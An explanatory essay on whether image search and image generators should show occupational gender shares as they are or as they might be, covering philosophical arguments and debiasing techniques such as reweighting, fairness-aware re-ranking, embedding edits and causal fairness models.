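The answer depends on why someone is searching. A person who wants to know who runs the largest companies should get an accurate answer, even if nearly all the people shown are men. A person who wants a picture to illustrate the job isn't asking about the workforce, so a search engine can reasonably show a higher share of women than the job really has. A search for just "CEO" is hard because it could mean either.

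Vox's *Why it's so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased* (2022) asks readers to imagine designing an image search engine for a world where 90% of chief executives are men. The search results could reflect that share and risk reinforcing stereotypes that help keep women out of top jobs, or show a more balanced mix that doesn't match reality.

### Three design options

Kay and colleagues had already described three options in 2015. The stereotype model exaggerates gender stereotypes or leaves already exaggerated results unchanged. The reality model matches the results to labour statistics. The balanced model shows women and men in equal, or closer to equal, shares. On their figures, if Google changed nothing, 100 people pictured in the results for "CEO" would include 11 women, fewer than the 27 under the reality model. The balanced model would include up to 50.

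The stereotype model might please users, who tend to prefer pictures that fit their expectations, and it gives them more pictures of the majority gender to choose from. But over time it could make their beliefs less accurate and reinforce stereotypes that limit people's careers. The reality model would change most results only slightly and could improve people's estimates of who does a job. It needs enough professional-looking pictures of the minority gender, since adding more "sexy construction workers" would not represent the job better.

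Kay and colleagues expect the balanced model to lower users' ratings at first. In the long run it might give people a less stereotyped view of the job, and the ratings might then recover. The researchers list lost accuracy as a drawback of the stereotype model but not of the balanced model, although a page with 50% women would also give people a wrong idea of who runs companies.

Their rating experiment gives a rough idea of how much users would mind. For an occupation in which 27% of workers are women, their statistical model implies that raising women's share of the page to 50% would reduce the odds of a user rating it at or above any given score by a little under a fifth. That is a real drawback, but probably one a search company could accept.

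However, the ratings don't show which option people would choose. Participants rated how well the pictures matched the search term, which measures what they expected to see. To find out what people would choose, researchers would have to tell them the real share, ask what the page should show, and check whether their answers changed with the reason for searching.

Kay and colleagues decline to pick a model. They want designers to know that they are already choosing one.

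### Pictures as facts or as illustrations

One argument for showing the world as it is rests on people's reliance on search engines for information. Devesh Narayanan argued in 2022 that people treat the top results as if the search engine were vouching for them, much as they would treat a person's testimony. If that applies to pictures, someone who sees ten men and ten women under "CEO" may wrongly conclude that half of CEOs are women. They would have little reason to doubt it, especially if they searched because they didn't know.

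Supporters of equal shares can reply that a page of pictures illustrates a role and doesn't have to match the makeup of the people who hold it. People already accept this in results for "bird", where chickens would fill much of the page if the pictures matched the world's bird population.

This reply is probably right about what most people want from the page, but people draw conclusions from pictures whether or not anyone intends it. For familiar jobs, even a large change in the pictures shifts people's estimates by only a few percentage points.

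Such a small effect weakens both sides' arguments, because equal shares would mislead people only slightly about chief executives and would do little to change how people see the job. It is inconsistent to claim that the pictures influence people enough to do good but not enough to mislead them. Pictures have much more influence when a job is unfamiliar, so both the possible benefit and the possible deception are larger.

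### Hiding inequality or preserving it

Showing men and women in equal shares could also hide the inequality that reformers want people to see. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are or as We Wish*, warns that if pictures greatly overstate the share of women who run large companies, the public may not realize how unequal the world is and may be less prepared to change it. Someone who wants more women in boardrooms could accept this argument. Silk also thinks that a young person who looks up chief executives should find some who aren't men.

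The opposing worry is that repeating the present share helps to preserve it. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024), who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, considers an image generator that consistently produces men when asked for a "CEO", an "intellectual" or a "director". Xiang argues that the generator might entrench existing stereotypes, and that people who used its pictures in films, art or other media would spread those stereotypes further.

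Both worries are predictions about how viewers will react to the pictures, and neither has much direct support. Silk cites no evidence that balanced pictures make people complacent. The evidence that male-dominated pictures keep women out of jobs is weak because it comes mostly from hypothetical hiring choices. A viewer who sees 19 men and one woman might be angry at the inequality or conclude that men are better suited to the job.

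Silk's argument is stronger against a search engine that idealizes everything, including its written answers and statistics, than against one that shows balanced illustrations alongside accurate figures. A sentence giving women's share of chief executives informs people better than a page of faces they would have to count, and it can also include the year and population it covers.

### Who is steering whom?

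Someone who wants more women in top jobs might still not want a search company to secretly change people's beliefs by adjusting the pictures of executives it shows. The same company can also adjust the pictures of immigrants or protesters for a bad cause.

Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, compare search engines to four human roles. They adapted the idea from a well-known account of how doctors can relate to patients:

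- A Customer Servant returns only what the query literally asks for.
- A Librarian uses other evidence, such as location and earlier searches, to work out what the person really wants.
- A Journalist also tries to give people a basic, balanced understanding of the subject and to avoid endorsing prejudice.
- A Teacher goes further and may hide relevant material that seems false, harmful or superficial.

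Coghlan and colleagues think today's search engines mostly act as Librarians. They say a search engine acts as a Journalist when it balances the gender and ethnicity of the pictures for "CEO". In their view, no role suits every search. The roles later on the list give more weight to what is good for users or society and less to what users ask for.

The usual reply to the charge of steering is that every ranking already reflects choices. Engineers tune search engines using people's ratings of how relevant the results are, and Google's published instructions for these raters ran to 168 pages. Search engines also learn from what earlier users clicked on.

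The way image search ranks pictures also affects what people see. Pearce et al. (2026), in *From authority to similarity*, examined Google results about climate change and biodiversity loss in six countries. The image results drew on fewer authoritative sources than ordinary search results did, and were narrow and similar across all six countries. The researchers attribute this to a shift from ranking pages by their links to ranking pictures by visual similarity. They didn't study occupations, but ranking by similarity could plausibly favour portraits that look like the usual picture of a man in a suit, even if nobody at Google had decided how many women to show.

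Deciding to match reality doesn't remove these choices either. If 11 of 100 pictures show women and the order is random, there is about a 49% chance that the first six show none. An engineer who wants an accurate page has to decide how many of the top results should, as a group, match the real proportion.

This shows that no page is neutral, but some choices may still be more acceptable than others. Ranking by clicks is meant to give people what they want, while raising the share of women is meant to give them what somebody thinks they or society should have. Coghlan and colleagues' scale reflects this difference.

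Ranking results by popularity has its own problems, though. *Answering machines* (2022), a philosophical paper on how to evaluate search engines, discusses a 2011 search by the scholar Safiya Noble, who typed "black girls" while looking for activities to do with her teenage nieces. The top results were all highly sexualized pages. One could defend them as what most people who typed those words wanted. The paper argues that Black women and girls probably far outnumbered the people whose searches had shaped the results, so those people were not much of a majority.

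The part of the objection that survives is the secrecy. A company can't avoid making choices about ranking, but it can disclose them.

### Which ideal?

People disagree about which ideal a search engine should show. Women could make up half the people in the results for "CEO", or they could appear in proportion to their share of all workers or of the senior managers from whom boards usually choose. Setting a standard for ethnicity is even harder because the ethnic mix of the population varies by country. A company that decides not to show the world as it is has to pick one of these standards, and many of its users will reject its choice.

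One argument for showing the world as it should be is that the present share has no special authority, because it is partly a product of exclusion. Xiang compares AI to a mirror. Representative data keep the mirror from being warped, but an accurate reflection of an unjust society is still unflattering. Developers also have more control over a model than over society, and Xiang argues that because people created AI, they have a stronger duty not to let it entrench society's problems.

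Xiang connects the dispute to two views of American discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law should stop people from treating individuals differently because of attributes such as race. Under antisubordination, it should dismantle the effects of past discrimination. On the second view, developers should take steps to make generated content less biased. Xiang expects such efforts to be politically fraught.

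Someone who wants search results to show the world as it is can accept that the share is unjust and still want to show it, just as a newspaper reports an injustice. Xiang answers the general complaint that correcting bias means tampering with the truth by arguing that all models are approximations and already contain errors. On this view, developers should think of these corrections as fixing errors in a direction that favours equity.

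That reply works for only part of the CEO example. Raising women's share of the pictures to 28%, their share of the workforce, would have corrected an error. Raising it further to 50% needs a separate moral argument, because at 28% the pictures would already match the workforce.

Xiang also distinguishes prediction from decision-making, where somebody has to judge what is right. Choosing which pictures an image search shows first is a decision, even though the search doesn't predict anything about a person or determine what happens to anyone. A company therefore can't justify its results page by accuracy alone.

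People can also disagree about the world as it is, because women's share of chief executives depends on which companies are counted. They can settle that disagreement by specifying the companies, but stating an ideal doesn't persuade others to share it. A search company could avoid some of the disagreement over ideals by setting a minimum share instead of a perfect one. People who disagree about whether half the executives should be women may still agree that a page with none illustrates the job poorly.

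### Can an accurate belief be unfair?

Philosophers have argued over the closely related question of whether people sometimes have to choose between believing what the evidence supports and treating others fairly.

Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) begins with an example from a CIA training text. A pilot reports that a Cambodian jet attacked an American plane. The pilot identifies jets correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 jets, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. A jet that the pilot calls Cambodian therefore has only a 12 in 29 chance, or 41%, of being Cambodian, which is much lower than someone who ignores the base rate would estimate.

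Gendler then describes a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its attendants were Black. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She insulted him by assuming he was an attendant, although the base rate at the club supported that assumption.

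Gendler argues that in a society structured by racial categories, people who reject those categories must either fail to take in some accurate information or spend mental effort controlling the associations it creates. Gendler calls either result an "epistemic cost", meaning that it harms their knowledge or reasoning, and concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

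Some people seem willing to disregard a relevant statistic when it correlates with race. Gendler cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial composition. Most of them, especially liberals, then rejected the same kind of statistic.

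Gendler's main examples involve race, but she says the problem arises for any widespread system of categories that people disavow. Applied to image search, her argument favours showing the world as it is. A balanced page of results doesn't show the base rate, so people who rely on the page may reason worse about who runs companies.

Rima Basu, another philosopher, disputes the idea that accuracy excuses a belief. Basu's example in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* is someone who believes, on the basis of your race, that you tip badly. The belief wrongs you, and Basu asks whether it still would if you did tip badly. An unjust world can supply plenty of evidence for racist beliefs, which challenges the usual explanation that they are wrong because they distort the facts or rest on bad reasoning.

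In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu responds to Gendler with "moral encroachment", the view that a belief needs more evidence when holding it could wrong someone. This builds on the familiar idea that a belief needs more evidence when acting on it is risky. If your wife thinks the bank is open on Saturday, her word is enough when you are in no hurry to deposit a cheque, but not when a late deposit would mean overdraft fees. Similarly, assuming that a Black man at a club is an attendant carries a moral risk, so the base rate alone isn't enough to justify it. On this view there is no conflict, because the unfair belief was never justified.

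Basu acknowledges that it is unclear when moral considerations should raise the standard of evidence and when they should lower it, and that people could manipulate the standard to suit themselves. Basu also acknowledges that the view is very demanding, since almost any belief about a person based on race would need extra evidence, but accepts this on the grounds that morality is often demanding.

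The Cosmos Club incident may not be the best test of either position. Franklin said all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was wearing a suit. The woman could see evidence that should have outweighed the base rate, so more careful reasoning would also have been fairer.

Basu's argument limits what people should conclude about an individual from a statistic about a group, but it doesn't justify misstating the statistic. Assuming that a particular woman at a meeting must be somebody's assistant could well wrong her, whereas believing that women ran about 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018 wrongs nobody. One can therefore accept the argument and still want search engines to report the true share.

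Pictures may blur this distinction, because they can strengthen an association without giving anyone a usable number. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) offers a possible solution to Gendler's dilemma. It argues that people can store discriminatory information without it always being active, and can arrange their surroundings to avoid triggering it. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* likewise argues that people can become less biased while learning more about society.

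These replies suggest making the workforce figure easy to find without repeating it in every illustration. Neither was written about image search, so it is unclear whether this would work there.

### Letting the purpose of the search decide

According to *Answering machines*, a search engine must work out what question a person is asking and then direct them to pages that help answer it. A result is relevant if it narrows down the possible answers to that question. Someone who types "how to cook devilled eggs" has asked a fairly clear question, but someone who types "devilled eggs" could be asking how to cook them, what they are or where they come from. A good search engine covers several of these possibilities.

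The same approach explains why a search for "CEO" has no single correct results page. If the person wants to count chief executives, the workforce share is the right answer. If they want to identify real ones, showing the right people matters more than matching any percentage. If they want to illustrate the job, many answers are acceptable, and a varied page may be more useful than an accurate sample.

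This seems the most promising of the intermediate answers, because it explains why both sides have a point. But it requires the search engine to work out why people are searching. It can infer this from their location and search history, which reduces their privacy, or ask them, which takes time.

Interpreting a query according to its most common purpose isn't neutral either. *Answering machines* argues that how a search engine repeatedly interprets an ambiguous query affects which information comes easily to people's minds. If it always treats "CEO" as a request for famous executives, people may come to think of the job mainly in terms of those executives.

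### Labels, controls and consultation

A label above the pictures would remove the secrecy. It could state that they show a wider range of people than the workforce does and give the real share. This would also address much of Silk's concern about hidden inequality, at least for people who read the label. A page that follows the reality model needs a label too, since users can't otherwise know whether it matches the Fortune 500 or all American employers.

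User controls go further by letting people choose between, say, results that match workforce shares and more varied ones. They respect people's autonomy, but their effect depends on how many people use them. Coghlan and colleagues note that people very rarely use search engines' existing advanced operators. If people used these controls as rarely, the company would still choose for nearly everyone by setting the default.

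That leaves the question of who should set the default. Suresh and Guttag wanted the people affected by the results to help make that decision. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, has argued that no single group, even a diverse group of professionals, should decide such questions, and that the public needs a meaningful say.

Consultation could make the choice more legitimate and reveal harms that engineers missed. It can't cover every search separately, so people would have to discuss rules for whole classes of searches, such as occupations. Even then, a student looking for role models, a picture editor and a labour economist would want different things from the same results page.

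### Four searches

The intermediate answers give clear results for some searches and much less clear ones for others:

| Search | Likely purpose | Reasonable result |
|---|---|---|
| "US presidents" | Identify real people | The actual presidents, all of them men so far |
| "Fortune 500 CEOs 2018" | Identify or count real people | About 5% women |
| "CEO stock photo" | Illustrate the job | A varied selection |
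| "CEO" | Unclear | A mixture, with an explanation |

Adding a woman to the search results for "US presidents" would be a factual mistake that no label or consultation could justify. Google's Gemini image generator made a similar mistake in 2024 with medieval British kings. A search for "future US president" would be different, because there is no list of future presidents to check the results against.

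The search "Fortune 500 CEOs 2018" also has a factual answer, but the order of the results still matters. If a search engine put all 24 women first, the top of the page would be misleading even though every picture was accurate. A label saying that 24 of the 500 were women would be more useful than any adjustment to the pictures. A filter that showed only the women would also be fine, because users would know what they had chosen.

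The people in stock photos of chief executives are usually models, so there is little reason for the results to match the gender split among real chief executives. The balanced model's main practical drawback is that it shows fewer pictures of the majority gender, but a picture editor who wants a man would still have plenty to choose from. A control over the gender mix would help editors who have a particular picture in mind.

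When someone searches for "CEO" alone, a search engine could split the page between real, named executives from a stated list, shown in proportion to that list, and illustrations of the job with a more varied mix of people. This would serve several purposes, but the company would still have to decide which part came first and how varied the illustrations should be. With 20 illustrations of one person each, matching the 28% share of women in the American labour statistics would mean showing about six women, and an even split would mean showing ten.

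## How can a system be built to show shares that differ from those in its data?

Builders can change the shares a system shows by reweighting its training examples, re-ranking its results, editing its internal representations or modelling a world in which gender has less effect. All of these methods need a target share, or a rule that implies one. The data can't supply either, because a record of how many chief executives are women doesn't establish how many a page should show.

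In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) suggest taking the target from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. For the CEO search, a baseline population could give a target of 5%, 11% or 28%, depending on which chief executives are counted. An even split would be a voluntary commitment. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) warn that any bias in the chosen population carries over to the results.

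Sometimes the measure of success implies a target. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests image search for skew by dividing each group's share of the top 100 results by its share of the dataset. The score is the largest absolute logarithm of that ratio for any group, averaged over searches. If 5% of the people in the dataset are women, results with 5% women get a perfect score of 0, and evenly split results get a poor score of 2.3. This is a sensible way to test whether the search adds skew of its own, but it treats the dataset's shares as correct by definition.

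### Reweighting the training examples

A model trained on 1,000 images captioned "CEO", 50 of them showing women, learns to show a woman with a probability of 5%. A team can change this by making some images count for more than others during training. If a group makes up a share p of the images and the target share is q, each image of that group gets a weight of q/p and every other image gets (1 − q)/(1 − p).

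Out of n examples, np belong to the group, so their total weight is np × q/p = nq. The rest have a total weight of n(1 − q). The weights still add up to n, so the group's share is now q.

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, each picture of a woman has a weight of 10 and each picture of a man about 0.53. The 50 women and the 950 men then both have a total weight of 500. If x is the probability that the model gives to a woman, the log loss becomes:

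L(x) = −500 ln(x) − 500 ln(1 − x)

This has its minimum at 50%, so the model learns the target as readily as it learned the original 5%.

The cost is a loss of information. Statisticians estimate it with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²), or about 190. Averages over the weighted images are therefore roughly as noisy as averages over 190 equally weighted ones, with margins of error 2.3 times as wide as 1,000 would give. More modest targets cost much less:

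| Target share of women | Weight of each woman | Weight of each man | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.2 | 0.94 | 930 |
| 28% | 5.6 | 0.76 | 473 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 190 |

The model still has only 50 pictures to learn from about what female executives look like. If one of the 50 women is standing beside a horse, that picture counts as much as ten. Reweighting also leaves any stereotypes within the group in place. If 20 of the 50 women appear in demeaning poses, so do 40% of the women in the reweighted data.

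Resampling has the same aim. The team can sample pictures of women more often during training, which has much the same effect as the weights, or throw away 900 pictures of men, leaving 100. Adding 900 new pictures of women would also give an even split. Only this last option adds information, but somebody has to find or take the pictures.

A low sampling temperature can also move the output away from the target share after training. At a temperature of 0.5, a learned share of 28% falls to about 13% in the output.

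*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) tested a sampling method that counters gender imbalance while an image search model trains. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, it reduced measured gender bias in the top ten results from 0.396 to 0.354, or about 11%, and the model found the right picture about as often as before. One likely reason the improvement was fairly small is that training doesn't change which pictures the search can choose from.

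### Re-ranking the results

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. Geyik and colleagues developed their re-ranking method for LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to search for job candidates. A machine learning model scores everyone who meets the search criteria, and the re-ranking step then enforces a target share for each gender.

For a group with target share p, the first k results should include at least pk of its members, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. The rule applies at every k, so a search engine can't meet an overall target by putting all the women at the bottom. The simplest version of the algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list one position at a time:

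1. It checks whether any group would fall below its minimum at this position. If so, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that would.
2. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

Suppose the target for women is 27% and every man has a higher score than every woman. The first three places go to men. At the fourth, 0.27 × 4 = 1.08, so the minimum rises to one and the algorithm picks the highest-scoring woman. The next four women appear in positions 8, 12, 15 and 19. The minimums for the first 20 results depend heavily on the target:

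| Target share of women | Minimum number in the first 20 | Latest position of the first woman |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 |
| 11% | 2 | 10 |
| 27% | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |

The greedy method always works with two or three groups. With four or more, it can fail because several groups can reach a new minimum at the same position, where only one candidate fits. Geyik and colleagues also offer a version that can move candidates it has already placed, and prove that it always meets the minimums. In their simulations, though, the greedy method did best at keeping high-scoring candidates near the top.

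LinkedIn tested the greedy version for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got re-ranked results. The proportion of searches that met the minimums for every gender rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the worse-represented gender's share typically rose from about 77% of its target to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the system to all Recruiter users. These message counts don't show whether employers hired more women.

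LinkedIn's target for each search was the gender split among the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If only 5% of them were women, a list with one woman in 20 counted as representative. The system therefore corrected skew that the scoring model had added, but not any historical bias in who qualified. Feng and Shah's remedy for Google's image results had the same limit, since it used current workforce shares. Both limits come from the choice of target, and either algorithm would also accept a target of 50%.

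Re-ranking pictures also raises the problem of how to score their relevance. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) re-ranked Google's pictures of people in various occupations and found a trade-off between relevance and fairness, with no method best at both. But for "CEO", relevance scores were low even when the program ranked by relevance alone, because the labels that software had extracted from the pictures had little to do with "chief executive officer". Pictures of chief executives mostly show people in suits. Moving a woman up the page for this search may therefore reduce real relevance by less than the drop in the scores.

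### Editing what the model has learned

A third approach changes the model's internal representations. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings trained on Google News. These embeddings represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a 300-dimensional space. Subtracting the arrow for "he" from the arrow for "she" gives a direction that roughly represents gender. The researchers combined the differences from ten such pairs, including "woman" and "man", into a single gender direction, g.

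They then removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". If w is the word's arrow, w · g measures how far it points along the gender direction, and the edited version is:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

The program then stretches w′ back to its original length. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both.

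Making every neutral word equally close to the male and female words in a pair in effect sets a target share of one half, although no share appears in the formulas. Somebody has to decide which words are neutral. "Queen" keeps its gender because the word's definition includes it, while "receptionist" loses its gender even though most receptionists are women. The edit can also remove useful differences, such as the fact that English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, so Bolukbasi and colleagues provide a gentler version too.

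Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remains after the edit. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embeddings and had a program sort the edited versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 words then correctly identified the original leanings of 88.9% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

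The leanings survive because removing one direction barely changes how close most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in a second method, which confines gender to one number during training so that users can discard it. With this method, the classifier still got 96.5% right.

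The clustering result probably overstates the problem a little. The words that leaned most strongly towards women included "bra" and "petite", and those that leaned towards men included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate clothing words from sports words even without gender bias. The classifier is more worrying, because software that screens résumés could use the same clues to favour men without seeing an applicant's gender.

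In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out that linear methods such as removing a direction protect only against linear classifiers, so a more flexible classifier can still recover the gender. They instead train one network to produce a version of the representation that is statistically independent of gender, and a second to rebuild the original from that version plus the gender. If the second network succeeds, the first has removed gender and kept everything else.

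As Simai and colleagues acknowledge, a method can remove all the information about gender and keep everything else only if everything else is already independent of gender. In data with historical bias, the other content is usually related to gender. If the men in a set of résumés have more years of management experience, for example, experience gives some information about gender, so hiding gender completely means altering the record of experience.

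Work on large language models has had more success with a narrower aim. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whom to interview, using résumés that signalled different races and genders. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompt told the model not to discriminate. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had simply reproduced historical bias.

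Karvonen and Marks then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for each of the two groups. They found the direction that separated the two averages and moved every activation to the midpoint along it. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. They wanted only to stop race and gender from affecting the decision, not to erase the concepts from the model.

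However, treating matching résumés equally doesn't produce a target share. If female applicants have less experience because earlier employers rejected them, the edited model will still select fewer of them for interviews. Reaching the target share would take a further step, such as re-ranking the applicants.

Teams can also edit the embeddings behind image search. CLIP, a widely used model, embeds pictures and text in the same space so that a search can compare them. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* reports that removing the CLIP features most closely related to gender cut measured bias by 18% to 24%. Searching with gender-balanced queries is simpler and may work better. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023), it reduced skew more than the other methods did on a dataset of professions. Some image generators similarly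 change users' prompts.

### Modelling a different world

The remaining approach starts from how an inequality arises. A causal graph uses arrows to show which things directly affect which others. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) use one to decide which effects of a characteristic such as gender count as discrimination.

One of their examples is hiring for construction work. An applicant's gender can affect the decision directly, through the number of children she has, or through her score on a strength test. Having children may also affect the test score. Suppose the company hires 40% of male applicants and 25% of female applicants, and the effects simply add up:

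| Path | Effect on women's hiring rate (percentage points) | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Gender → hiring | −5 | May the company prefer men as such? |
| Gender → children → hiring | −4 | May it count children against a woman? |
| Gender → strength test → hiring | −5 | Does the job justify the test? |
| Gender → children → strength test → hiring | −1 | Should it excuse a lower score that results from having children? |

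Nabi and Shpitser consider the first two paths unfair. They accept the strength test for construction jobs but wouldn't accept it for accounting jobs. Removing the effects of the first two paths raises women's hiring rate to 34%. The fourth path is harder to judge because it involves both children and a legitimate test. Removing its effect as well would raise the rate to 35%.

Every arrow on a path from gender to hiring requires a judgment of this kind. An arrow from age to the strength test doesn't require one about gender, because gender doesn't affect age. With good data and the right assumptions, researchers can estimate the numbers in the middle column, but they can't use those numbers to answer the questions beside them.

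Once someone has decided which paths are unfair, Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one among those in which the unfair effects are zero or within a set limit. They fit the model to the data as well as possible under that constraint. The model then has to treat each new applicant as if she came from the fair world, which can mean ignoring some facts about her and averaging over the values those facts might have had there.

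They tried this on data about defendants in Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. They counted the direct effect of race as unfair and any effect through prior convictions as fair. An unconstrained model was right 67.8% of the time, the constrained model 66.4%, and a model that left out race 64.0%. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because the test compares predictions for a fair world with what happened in the real one.

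In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) instead propose a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected characteristics have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. They base this on the many laws that require decision-makers to treat people who differ only in a protected characteristic as equals, a requirement they think also covers the characteristic's later effects. In the construction example, all four effects would disappear and women's hiring rate would rise to 40%.

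Data from that world doesn't exist, so they approximate it by "warping" real data. Each person keeps their rank within their own group but gets the value that someone of the same rank has in the other group. To illustrate this with the same kind of data about defendants, they changed the number of prior offences for non-White defendants to match the distribution among White defendants of similar age and the same gender. One 63-year-old man's prior offences fell from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%. Predictions for non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, though they rose for about a quarter of them.

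Removing every path seems reasonable when the records partly reflect how a society has treated people, as records of prior offences may, but it is harder to defend for the strength test. A woman with a typical score for women would be given the typical score for men, but would still have to lift the same loads. Bothmann and colleagues' scheme partly allows for such cases because it requires people outside machine learning to decide which characteristics are protected, what makes two people equal for a given task, and how treatment should depend on that equality.

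These methods were designed for decisions about people, but they also suggest a way to choose a target for the CEO search. If gender had no effect on who becomes a chief executive, about half of chief executives would be women. Someone who considers some of the causal paths from gender to becoming a chief executive fair, perhaps those that run through freely chosen careers, would arrive at a lower share. People can then debate the fairness of each path separately instead of arguing over a single number.

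It also requires knowing the graph. *Privilege Scores* (2025) describes this as an obvious drawback of such methods, and *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) calls for estimating the error at every step, beginning with the graph. If something unmeasured affects both the strength score and the hiring decision, it may be impossible to work out the size of an unfair effect from the data. Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure in some such cases than make a correction that preserves discrimination.

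### Labels, intersecting groups and missing pictures

To enforce a target share of women, a system needs labels showing which pictures are of women. Most pictures lack these labels, so teams often use software to guess gender from appearance. Appearance is an imperfect guide to gender and a worse one to race, and the usual categories leave many people out. Oesterling and colleagues had to put Middle Eastern and Latino people in an "Others" category to make two datasets compatible.

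A system that relies on a fairly accurate classifier can still miss its target share badly when one group is rare. Suppose 11 of 100 pictures show women and the classifier mislabels 10% of each gender. It will label about 19 pictures as showing women, and only about 10 of those labels will be correct. If the system then fills half of a 20-picture page with pictures labeled as women, the page will contain about 5.4 women on average, a share of about 27% instead of the intended 50%.

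*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) proposes a way to reduce bias without group labels, by erasing concepts that a program finds in the text of people's profiles. One version reduced the gap between groups in how often a model found the correct cases from 4.5 to 1.5 points on data from Stack Overflow, a programming site, but only from 6.0 to 5.4 on data from a related site.

Targets for separate characteristics can also leave out people who belong to two groups. A page with ten white women and ten Black men is evenly split by both gender and race, but shows no Black women. Targets for every combination soon become impossible to meet. Two genders, five racial categories and three age bands make 30 combinations, more than a page of 20 pictures can hold.

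Oesterling and colleagues measure the largest gap between any group's share of image search results and its share of a reference population. Their algorithm finds the group with the largest gap, adds a limit on that gap, chooses the most relevant pictures that satisfy all the limits so far, and repeats. They tested it on ten occupation searches of a face dataset. Indian men made up 21.2% of the ordinary search results and Indian women 2.8%. The new method's results were exactly half women and 20% from each of five racial categories, but the shares of the ten combinations of gender and race still ranged from 7% to 13%, when an even split would have given each 10%.

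Finally, there may not be enough suitable pictures. If a search finds 100 pictures and only 11 show women, re-ranking can keep a nearly even split for the first 23 results, but after that there are too few women. Geyik and colleagues assume that every group has enough candidates, but note that it would be easy to add a rule for choosing from another group when one runs out. Some of the pictures may also be unsuitable. A program that only counts women would promote the models in skimpy costumes that Kay and colleagues found among the construction workers. When there are too few suitable pictures, reordering or reweighting won't help, and someone has to photograph more women at work or generate the pictures.

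## What happened when image generators were steered toward diversity?

Steering made pictures of people at work more varied, but it also led Google's Gemini to draw Black Vikings and people of colour in Nazi uniforms. Later tests suggest that checking the facts behind a prompt reduces such errors. Fact-checking doesn't help much with a prompt like "a CEO", because the facts don't determine how many women to show.

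### Stable Diffusion before the fixes

Early tests gave developers good reason to intervene. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared the results with American labour statistics. Women were a slight majority of real flight attendants but 100% of the generated ones. White people were 56% of real software developers and 99% of the generated ones.

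The researchers sorted the faces with CLIP, which is also part of Stable Diffusion, so the labels could reflect the same stereotypes as the images. For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters avoided this problem by judging the gender in every picture themselves. They generated 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related words. Women were about 3% of the generated judges, compared with 34% of real American judges.

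The reporters also found skewed skin tones. About 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers showed darker skin, although 70% of real fast-food workers in the US are white. The pictures of CEOs were closer to reality. More than 80% showed lighter skin, and more than 80% of American CEOs are white. This comparison is rough because skin tone isn't the same as race. But if it holds, any objection to the CEOs' skin tones would be about historical bias, whereas the shortage of female judges was an error that a more accurate model would correct.

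### Filters, weights and extra words

A developer who wants different images can change the training data, fine-tune the finished model on images with the preferred mix, steer the model while it generates an image, or add words to the user's prompt.

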